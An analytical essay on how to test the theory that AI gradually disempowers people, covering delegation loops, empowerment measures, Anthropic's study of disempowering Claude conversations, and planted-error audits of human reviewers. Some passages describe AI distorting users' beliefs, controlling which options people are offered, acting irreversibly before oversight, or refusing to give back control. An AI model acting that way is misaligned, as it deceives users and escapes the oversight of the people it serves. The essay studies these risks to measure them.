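Data on employers' training mostly concern AI skills. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, found that 23% of employers had trained staff in AI and 18% had recruited people with AI expertise. These employers are investing in some human skills because of AI. But a law firm could pay for courses on AI tools while cutting the years of document review through which junior lawyers learn to judge a contract, and CIPD's figures would include only the courses. A proper test needs data on each firm's training budget, broken down by skill, and its expectations about AI.

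Training can also decline without anyone deciding to cut it. In Anthropic's survey, some senior staff said that junior colleagues now asked Claude questions they used to ask senior staff. A financial company told Armstrong and Shah that its teams seemed to collaborate less as they used more AI. Colleagues pass on much professional knowledge in conversations like these, which don't appear in training budgets. This route could prove more important than anticipation. It is also harder to detect, because the loss would appear only years later, when the junior staff became responsible for difficult decisions.

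Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 83% of students regularly use AI in their studies and that excessive reliance on it is widespread. Employees show the same pattern, but less strongly. The students are still investing in education, since they remain enrolled, but they may be gaining less skill from it.

### Whether lost skill leads to more delegation

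Kulveit and colleagues' cycle is self-reinforcing only if delegation reduces skill and reduced skill causes more delegation. The strength of these two effects also matters.

Suppose a firm begins to delegate 10% more of its work. Let *a* be the skill lost for each extra point of delegation, and *b* the further delegation caused by each point of lost skill. The first 10 points then cause another 10 × *ab*, those cause 10 × (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is less than 1, the total is

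Total increase = 10 / (1 − *ab*)

If *ab* is 0.1, delegation ends up about 11 points higher, so the cycle hardly matters. If *ab* is 0.5, delegation rises by 20 points and then stops. *ab* must be at least 1 for delegation to keep growing until something else limits it. Evidence that both effects exist would therefore not be enough to show a runaway process.

The experiments above suggest that *a* is above zero, at least for people who are still learning. There is very little evidence on *b*, and it is mixed. Some engineers in Anthropic's survey said they used Claude mainly for things they knew little about, which suggests that people with less skill delegate more. But Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that Claude did more work per instruction for users with more expertise. Experts may be able to delegate more because they give clearer instructions and can judge the results.

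These findings compare different people or different tasks, so they cannot show what happens when one person's skill declines. Rising delegation over time does not establish that skill has declined either, because people can delegate more as they come to trust a tool without losing the ability to do the work themselves. One Anthropic engineer, for example, compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

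An experiment could estimate *b* directly. An employer could randomly assign half its staff to do some work without AI each week for six months, then let everyone choose how much to delegate. If those who had kept practising delegated less and found more errors, lost skill would be part of the reason for delegation. If both groups delegated equally, cost and convenience would be better explanations, and the self-reinforcing part of the theory would look weaker for that kind of work.

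### Firms that took work back

When firms reverse delegation to AI, it is evidence that competition does not always reward it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a human.

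Klarna kept the assistant and continued to expand its role after this change, which news stories often present as a retreat from AI. By November 2025 the company said the assistant did the work of 853 agents. Klarna corrected one effect of delegation that customers disliked while delegating more overall. Customers had enough influence to get a human agent when they wanted one, which counts against the strong version of the oversight claim, but the assistant's growing role fits the mild version.

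After introducing an AI system to answer calls, Australia's Commonwealth Bank decided to cut 45 customer service jobs, but it reversed the decision in August 2025. The workers' union had challenged the cuts, saying call volumes were rising and managers were having to answer phones. The bank admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. Jedlička criticises the gradual disempowerment argument for neglecting this kind of organised resistance. The union succeeded partly because the bank still needed the workers, so the case does not show that a union could do the same once AI could handle the calls.

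Two well-known cases cannot show how common reversals are, because companies announce new AI systems more readily than failures, and many projects end before anyone outside hears of them. At one large insurer in the MIT study, staff proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023, and the company put about 30 into operation. The other proposals don't count as reversals because the company had never delegated that work, but they are evidence that managers choose where to delegate.

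Reversals also become harder if the people who could do the work have left or lost their skills. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank could still find people to answer customers' questions because the job does not take years to learn. A hospital that let its radiologists go would have to wait for new ones to train. The theory therefore predicts that reversals will become rarer and more expensive the longer a firm has delegated skilled work. Researchers could test this by recording how long firms take to restore human work after an AI system fails, and how well the people they bring back do it.

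## How to measure lost influence rather than use of AI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. We can't tell from this estimate whether Anthropic's staff lost influence over that research or gained some because they could run projects they used to have no time for. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, raises this problem for many proposals to track gradual disempowerment. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would be glad AI was doing so much for them.

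The post suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews. People may have lost influence if they say so, if they can no longer predict what a system will do, or if they approve AI decisions without checking them. For example, an artist who can make the picture they have in mind has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result, even if both end up with a picture they like.

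### Influence as the difference people can make

Researchers who study AI agents in simulated worlds have a formal measure of influence, called empowerment. It is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Suppose someone can press one of two buttons, and each reliably produces a different result. That person has one bit of influence. Now suppose an AI system ignores the button half the time and picks a result at random. The person still gets the result they chose three quarters of the time, but their influence is much smaller:

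1 + 0.75 × log₂(0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits

In a simple case of relative disempowerment, an AI system produces the same pleasant result whichever button a person presses. The person's empowerment is then zero, even if they are perfectly happy.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares empowerment with measures of which outcomes remain possible. In the example where the AI ignores half the button presses, both results still happen, so a measure of possible outcomes would show no loss.

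Empowerment has its own weaknesses. *A few quick thoughts* gives the example of someone holding a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, who would score very highly but have little real power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) adds that empowerment does not account for what people want, so it cannot show whether they can still get it. A rival measure, POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. But a person who receives rewards whatever they do would also score highly, so POWER counts luck as control.

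Researchers cannot calculate these scores for a national economy because nobody can list all its possible states. The scores are more useful as a guide to designing practical tests. A good test changes what people decide, or what they ought to decide, and checks whether the outcome changes too.

### The indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed

Kulveit and colleagues list indicators for each of the three systems they discuss. Data already exist for some of these indicators, but not for most of the ones that come closest to measuring influence.

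| System | Proposed indicator | Data in 2026 | Main problem as an early test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share of GDP | Official statistics | Fell for decades before generative AI |
| Economy | AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No standard series | Shows income from AI, not who controls it |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | None; company figures on delegated tasks come closest | No agreed meaning of "major" or "mainly" |
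| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | None | Needs access to company records |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Researchers could compile it from company accounts | Also rises if a few owners get richer |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by people | Partial | Hard to tell who made what |
| Culture | How common and deep relationships with AI are | Partial, including data from Claude | People may gain or lose from them |
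| Culture | AI's ability to persuade, move people or create ideologies | Partial, from experiments | Shows what AI could do, not what it has done |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Researchers can calculate it from published laws | Laws grow complex for other reasons |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Individual cases | Much of the security work is secret |
| State | How well democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Long-running democracy data sets | Many causes besides AI |

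Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence in one system becomes influence in another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying. This would be relevant to step five of their argument, that damage spreads between systems.

The share of corporate decisions made by AI has the same flaw as adoption figures, because it measures how much AI is used rather than how much influence people have lost. An AI system might choose every route for a shipping company while managers decide which ports to serve. The company would record thousands of AI decisions a day and only a few human ones, but the human ones would matter more. To measure influence, researchers would have to weight each decision by how much depends on it, and there is no accepted way to do that yet.

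The best existing data are on democracy. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* draws on a data set that covers more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, with contributions from over 4,200 scholars and other experts. The data meet one condition for an early test, an observable outcome and a standard to compare it with, but not the other two. Elections can lose influence because a leader has captured the courts without using AI. If the leader did use AI, the decline would fit the concentration-of-power account at least as well as gradual disempowerment. To attribute a decline to AI, researchers would need to compare governments that adopted the same systems at different times.

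*Tracking AI Influence*, one of two projects that aim to combine such measures, is a public dashboard that follows indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news. A dashboard can reveal a trend early, but it is only as reliable as its indicators, and readers could easily mistake rising adoption figures for proof of disempowerment.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of how power is shifting between groups such as technology companies, universities and civil society. They have completed only the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in the handbook they follow. The index would compare groups of people with each other rather than with AI, so it would be most useful for testing the concentration-of-power account.

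A single index would also hide opposite movements. If workers' bargaining power fell by ten points and voters' influence rose by ten, an equally weighted average would stay the same. Researchers should publish the components separately so that others can test the gradual disempowerment prediction that losses in one system will spread to others.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud tried to separate harmful uses of AI from helpful ones. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

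One example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could distort the resident's view of reality by wrongly convincing them that the land is only scrub. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to rank economic needs above nature. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that does not express their position.

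The study covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment is barely relevant, such as coding help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

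| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

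The last column can exceed the one before it because it also includes cases of moderate potential. It probably undercounts these cases, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

Severe potential was rare, but mild potential of each kind appeared in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

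These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the rate for reality distortion. The filter also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

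**The apparent rise.** Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued for several months instead of jumping at the release, so the new models alone probably do not explain it. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

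Better models could even raise the rate by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations, of which 40,000 are complaints about simple errors and 3,000 others have potential for disempowerment. If a new model halves the complaints, users rate only 80,000 conversations, and the share with potential for disempowerment rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though those 3,000 conversations are unchanged. Anthropic could test this explanation by taking a random sample of all conversations each month. It could also give the same opening messages to old and new models to see whether the models themselves respond differently.

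Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. They gave fewer than average when they appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, according to Anthropic. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave favourable ratings, perhaps because they never realised the beliefs were false.

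If a company trains its models on immediate approval, it could therefore reward disempowering answers without intending to. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts the answers people would favour and helps to train assistants. They used it to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it ranked highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so this part of training neither worsened nor corrected the problem.

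This is good evidence about individuals, but weak evidence about whether people are losing collective influence. A user who sends an ex-partner a message written by Claude may regret it deeply, yet their employer and government need them as much as before. A worker who loses their job to AI could still have accurate beliefs and act on their own values. That worker is fully empowered by the study's definition, despite having lost the influence that came from being needed.

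Individual distortions would affect collective decisions if they pointed the same way. Suppose 1,000 residents ask AI to draft comments on the forest. Random errors in the drafts would largely cancel out, and the council would still get a fair picture of opinion. But if every draft misstated the resident's views by leaning slightly towards development, the council could reach a different decision. A study of collective influence would therefore compare a large group's views before using AI with the views expressed in its comments afterwards.

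The study measures something observable today, but its results do not favour gradual disempowerment over rival views, because the adjustment view and the others also allow for some people getting bad advice from a new technology. The study also cannot fully attribute its results to AI, because it has no comparison with similar people who asked a friend or searched the web instead.

### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

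In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, measure collective influence more directly. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

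In this example, a panel of three people, Ana, Ben and Cara, decides by majority. Any two of them can settle a decision, so there are three minimal coalitions. All three together are also decisive, but not minimal, because they would still have a majority if one member left. The table shows what happens when AI systems replace Cara and then Ben.

| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Wholly human |
|---|---|---|
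| Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana and Ben; Ana and Cara; Ben and Cara | 3 |
| Ana, Ben, AI 1 | Ana and Ben; Ana and AI 1; Ben and AI 1 | 1 |
| Ana, AI 1, AI 2 | Ana and AI 1; Ana and AI 2; AI 1 and AI 2 | 0 |

With one AI member, Ana and Ben can still decide anything they agree on, but if they disagree, the AI's vote decides. With two AI members, Ana needs at least one of their votes to win, and together they can outvote her.

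The count can fall quickly in larger groups. A panel of nine that decides by majority has 126 minimal coalitions of five members. If *h* of the nine are people, the share that is wholly human is

Share wholly human = C(*h*, 5) / 126

where C(*h*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five people from *h*. Replacing one person with AI cuts the share from 100% to 44%, and replacing a second cuts it to 17%. Yet until AI holds five of the nine seats, the remaining people can still win every vote if they all agree. The same panel therefore fits both readings of the theory. People who disagree with each other lose influence with each replacement, while a united group keeps control until a threshold and then loses it at once.

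Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Membership matters most for distinguishing gradual disempowerment from concentration of power. If Ben and Cara lose their votes, the only minimal decisive coalition is Ana by herself. That coalition is entirely human, but Ben and Cara have lost all their influence to her.

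The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would fit this, and so would a jury that must be unanimous, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. Researchers therefore have to look at who is in the minimal coalitions as well as how many coalitions there are.

They also have to find out who controls the AI members. If Ana writes the instructions for both AI systems and they follow her faithfully, she effectively has three votes. The panel in the last row of the table would then be a case of concentrated power, even though none of its minimal coalitions is wholly human. To check this, an auditor could have Ana change her instructions on some decisions and see whether the AI systems' votes change.

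Researchers can already apply the model to boards, courts and committees with written voting rules. But few of these bodies give AI a formal vote, so the count would show no change in most of them. An AI system with an official title, such as Albania's AI minister, may still need a person's agreement to decide anything.

### When AI chooses the options

AI can also gain influence without a vote by shaping the options people consider, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. People may not know about the options that AI left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three ways AI could erode human agency. The other two are removing people from decisions and giving AI a place in the deciding group.

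Suppose the original panel is deciding whether to build a park, a library or a clinic, with these preferences:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | Library |

An AI system with no vote chooses which two of the three proposals the panel votes on. If it offers the park and the library, the park wins by two votes to one. If it offers the library and the clinic, the library wins, and if it offers the clinic and the park, the clinic wins. The AI can get any of the three results by choosing which proposal to leave out. All three minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, so the count does not change.

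Circular preferences like these are unusual, but agenda control does not depend on them. If all three members prefer the clinic and the AI leaves it off the agenda, they cannot choose it.

In recruitment, for example, software can reject most applicants even when people make every visible decision. College Recruiter's *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers that they review applications* (2026) describes software that scores 1,000 applications, puts 50 at the top and leaves 950 in lower piles. If a recruiter reads only the top 50, the software has rejected 95% of the applicants before the recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager makes the job offer.

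An employer that uses software to screen job applications could test how much influence its recruiter has lost by adding ten randomly chosen rejected applications, unmarked, to the recruiter's list. If the recruiter hardly ever picks them, the software is applying roughly the recruiter's own standards and saving a lot of reading. If the recruiter picks them about as often as the others, the software is rejecting applicants on grounds the recruiter does not share. Adoption figures cannot distinguish the first case, which empowers the recruiter, from the second, which disempowers them.

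Researchers can run this test now, and random selection lets them attribute the result to the software. To show a loss of human influence, they also need to compare the software with human screening, because assistants and recruitment agencies have always kept some applications from the people who make the final choice.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch data protection authority recommends the same measure as a starting point. But a low override rate may simply mean the AI is usually right.

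*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers change 1% of its decisions, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If they change 4%, the comparison is less informative, because they may have caught every error or changed only correct decisions.

Planting errors removes this ambiguity because the auditor knows which cases are wrong. *A few quick thoughts* suggests sending reviewers examples they should reject and recording how many they approve. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, includes a similar exercise called mystery shopping, where an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The regulator expects organisations to log overrides but only suggests that they consider mystery shopping.

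Researchers have run such tests in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

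These figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone, so some of the gap may come from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* addresses this with an experiment on 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below its baseline. Both experiments were simulations, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, a high error rate for a product that a hospital would keep using. The experiments show that people can defer to bad advice, but not how often they do so at work.

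*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a general weakness of the field: most research is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Planting errors in real work would help, provided the auditor removes them before they affect anyone.

A workplace test needs many planted errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of them in the first year, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% in the second. That takes about 80 planted errors each year, if the results are independent. Detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290 each year. A firm that plants ten errors a year would probably miss either decline, so a null result would be very weak evidence that reviewers are still catching as many errors.

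Catching an error also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. A reply to *A few quick thoughts* points out that planted errors tend to test expected failures and can miss problems with an organisation's incentives. Staff may keep quiet because they fear liability, or managers may respond too slowly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but work poorly, and recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes.

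An audit should therefore track whether each planted error is noticed, reported and corrected. If reviewers notice 80% of errors and report 70% of those, and managers act in time on half of the reports, the organisation corrects only 28% of the errors. A test that measured only whether reviewers notice errors would have given it a score of 80%.

AI agents are harder to audit this way, because they can take damaging or irreversible actions before anyone sees a final result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working. Auditors would have to plant errors mid-task and see whether anyone stops the agent in time.

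Another method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership, then begins to doubt this because an algorithm scored the candidate 9. An auditor can then see how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer. The auditor can also check whether they switch less often when the AI is wrong, since reviewers who switch only when it is right are using it well.

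Repeated audits with planted errors come closest, among the methods available today, to meeting all three conditions. Auditors can observe how many errors reviewers catch, and can attribute differences to AI by telling some reviewers that a piece of work came from AI and others that the same work came from a colleague. They would distinguish the oversight claim from slow diffusion by checking whether catch rates for serious decisions fall faster in more competitive industries. A single audit cannot show a decline, because reviewers may have been just as careless before AI.

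### Working without the AI

People's ability to take work back from AI is separate from how much influence they have now. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The ICO guidance suggests having a fallback and agreeing on how long the organisation could rely on it while developers fix the AI. An organisation can test its fallback by switching the AI off for a week and measuring the speed and quality of the work.

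An auditor who compared a trial without AI only with current output would mistake a larger workload for a severe loss of skill. Suppose an insurance office handled 100 claims a day before it adopted AI and now handles 300 with the same staff. During a week without AI, the staff handle 90 a day, with as few mistakes as before adoption. They have lost about 10% of their former speed, so their skills are mostly intact. But they can handle only 30% of the present workload, so the office could not give up AI for long without hiring many more people or turning customers away.

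A poor result in one trial of working without AI is compatible with the adjustment view, because people can depend on a tool without being disempowered. A series of trials would be more informative, because it could show whether going back becomes slower and more expensive over time, as gradual disempowerment predicts. Competition might also discourage firms from paying to maintain their ability to go back. If firms regularly practise working without AI and stay competitive, that would count against the theory.

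Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human control might become permanent. People may have lost the skills to take over, AI may be too deeply embedded to remove cheaply, and AI systems already in control might not give power back. Trials can provide evidence on skills and cost but not on the third reason, because they are possible only where people can still switch the AI off.

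## How far null or mixed findings should change belief

Employment studies have produced mixed results, but they will remain the main evidence on gradual disempowerment until employers run repeated audits with planted errors. The more surprising a null result would be if the theory were true, the more it should lower someone's confidence in the theory.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a finding should change belief. We multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the finding if that hypothesis is true, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. To update the odds between two hypotheses, we only need to multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that people who start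 from different probabilities can still agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to the threshold reading, in which people keep their influence until AI can do nearly everything, and 30% to the gradual reading, in which they lose it roughly in step with their replacement. They give the other 40% to neither process occurring. Then a study of firms that adopted AI finds no effect on employment.

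| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of a null result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reading | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 35% |
| Gradual reading | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 16% |
| No such process | 40% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 49% |

The products add up to 0.77, and dividing each by 0.77 gives the last column. The probabilities of a null are assumptions about a study that would detect an effect 60% of the time if the gradual reading were true and report a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing were happening.

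The combined probability of the two disempowerment readings falls from 60% to 51%, and the whole fall comes from the gradual reading. Two people who were equally worried before the study can therefore be right to respond very differently. Someone who had already dismissed the gradual reading would lower their probability for the threshold reading from 43% to 42%, while someone who had dismissed the threshold reading would lower theirs for the gradual reading from 43% to 24%.

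A weaker study should change belief less. If a null has a probability of 0.7 under the gradual reading instead of 0.4, the combined probability of the two readings falls only to 56%. The Danish workplace study covers roughly this range. Its probability of finding a null was 0.36 if employers turned all the time chatbots saved into shorter hours, and 0.79 if they turned half of it into shorter hours. With equal weight on these two cases, the probability of the gradual reading is 21%.

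If the stronger study had found an effect, the gradual reading would rise to 78% and the threshold reading would fall from 30% to 13%, because the finding is six times as probable under the gradual reading. If nothing happens before the threshold, the threshold reading and "no such process" predict the same early results, so no early study can change the odds between them. A supporter who says nulls do not count because AI has not reached the threshold therefore cannot cite weak hiring of beginners as support for the threshold reading.

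A 5% chance of a false alarm is unrealistically low for most real studies. Remote work or interest rates could produce a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, and the adjustment view also predicts losses in particular occupations. The fifth row of the next table therefore sets the chance of a positive result from such causes at 30% when the process is absent, and raises the other two probabilities of a positive result to 33% and 70%.

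| Evidence | Threshold reading | Gradual reading | No such process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Null from the stronger study | 35% | 16% | 49% |
| Null from the weaker study | 31% | 24% | 44% |
| Positive result with few other explanations | 13% | 78% | 9% |
| Positive result that other causes could easily produce | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| That ambiguous positive plus the stronger null | 31% | 29% | 40% |

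### Mixed findings

The last row resembles the actual record, in which exposure studies tend to find a gap and the Danish comparison of adopters finds none. If the errors in the two studies are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply. For the gradual reading over no process, the ratio is 2.33 from the ambiguous positive result and 0.42 from the null result. Their product is 0.98, so the two findings together leave belief almost unchanged.

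The Danish null and the positive finding cancel out only if they test the same claim. Anticipatory disinvestment could affect adopters and non-adopters alike, and comparing the two groups would then miss it, so the Danish null barely weakens the positive finding as evidence for disinvestment.

Counting the same evidence several times leads to overconfidence. Three independent nulls like the one in the first table would cut the probability of the gradual reading to 3%. If three papers analysed the same payroll records for the same months, they would add little to a single study, and the probability should stay close to the 16% that one null gives. Treating successive editions of the Stanford payroll study as separate confirmations would be the same mistake.

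Studies with separate data can still share a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a popular set of exposure ratings mostly identifies jobs that people can do from home. Suppose also that, if it does, every study using the ratings would find a gap regardless of AI's effects. If the ratings are sound, each study has the same 60% and 5% chances of a positive result as before.

| | One positive study | Three positive studies |
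|---|---|---|
| Probability under the gradual reading | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Probability under no such process | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The three agreeing studies are weaker evidence together than one would be alone. With 60% power, at least one of the three would probably miss a real effect, while a shared flaw would make them agree every time. Treating them as independent would mean cubing the likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for one study, which wrongly gives about 23. A single positive study with ratings known to be free of the flaw would have a likelihood ratio of 12, so the next study should use a different measure, even if its sample is smaller.

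Selective reporting also inflates support. Suppose 20 teams look for an effect and publish only if they find one. Even if no gradual process exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will report an effect. Under the gradual reading, at least one such report is almost certain, so the existence of a positive paper has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. A reader who did not know about the other teams would use 12. If the reader then learned that 19 of the 20 teams had found nothing, the 20 results together would be strong evidence against the gradual reading, which predicts about 12 positive results.

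A single team can create the same problem by trying many age groups and exposure measures and reporting the most striking combination. Selective reporting can also favour null results, since a company that sells AI has a reason to publish reassuring results and keep others private.

### Blaming a supporting assumption

So far the example has left out the background assumptions that each hypothesis needs to predict a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that scientists derive a prediction from a theory together with a group of such assumptions. If the prediction fails, they know that something in the group is wrong, but not what. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

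When a prediction fails, blaming an assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

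Bayes' rule can divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula that Strevens derived in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Let *h* be the theory and *a* the supporting assumption. If the result is impossible when both are true and certain otherwise, then

P(*h* after the result) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a* | *h*)) / (1 − P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*))

where P(*a* | *h*) is how probable the assumption was, before the result, if the theory is true. Start the gradual reading at 30%, and let the assumption be that AI was already capable enough for its effects to appear. Someone who was 90% sure of this should cut the gradual reading to 4%. Someone who was 50% sure should cut it to 18%, and someone who was only 20% sure should cut it to 26%. Employment studies never make a result quite impossible, so the real falls would be smaller.

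Keeping a theory after a failed prediction can therefore be reasonable, as Gershman stresses, if the person already doubted the assumption. It is much less reasonable for someone who said a month earlier that AI was good enough to replace most office workers.

A failed prediction is weaker evidence against a theory when the prediction depends on more assumptions. If it depends on a single assumption that is 80% likely, a failed prediction lowers the probability of the gradual reading from 30% to 8%. If it depends on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 51%, and the probability of the gradual reading falls to 17%. Supporters of gradual disempowerment can point to three such assumptions that may have failed: AI may not be capable enough yet, organisations may be slow to adopt it, or society may have responded in time.

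*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that Duhem's problem does not make testing impossible, because scientists can measure how well the auxiliary assumptions have stood up to tests. To apply this to the three excuses, the people who use them would have to say in advance what would make each one no longer valid.

### When the three excuses expire

The threshold reading sets a very high bar, so it is fair to defend it by saying that AI is not capable enough yet. That defence does not work for anticipatory disinvestment, which requires only that people expect automation. For the mild claim about oversight, the defence stops working for each task once AI does that task to a standard that customers accept and for less than a person would cost, including the cost of checking. Judging by Klarna's figures, this seems to have already happened for much routine customer service. For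 the threshold reading, the defence would stop working if machines became the cheaper choice in nearly every role. If organisations kept depending on people's cooperation for years after that, the threshold reading would be wrong.

Slow adoption could also plausibly explain null or mixed findings, since earlier technologies often took decades to spread. But the longer firms can delay adoption without losing business, the weaker the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe must be. Defending the theory this way for many years would therefore undermine it. This defense also means accepting much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change.

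Researchers should judge firm by firm, rather than for a whole economy, whether low adoption can still explain a null result. Most French firms with at least 20 employees already use generative AI, but many may use it only for occasional drafting. A researcher could decide in advance to reject this explanation for a firm once AI has handled more than half the volume of some task there for two years. These numbers are arbitrary, but any fixed rule would stop people from redefining adoption after each null result.

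"Society responded in time" is the hardest excuse to check, because pressure that people have successfully resisted can look the same as no pressure. Anyone who uses this excuse should have to name the response, show that it came before the expected harm, and compare places that responded with places that did not. The excuse fails if people keep just as much influence where nobody responded. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ, so they could provide such comparisons.

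A successful response would be consistent with the claim that the pressure exists, but would count against the claim that people cannot resist it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", since the more value a rule sacrifices, the more reason firms have to get around it. They also expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to fall behind economically. Both predictions can be tested. If costly protections survive for years and the countries that adopted them keep up economically, the response was more than a stopgap.

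### Jedlička's criticism and the missing counter-reactions

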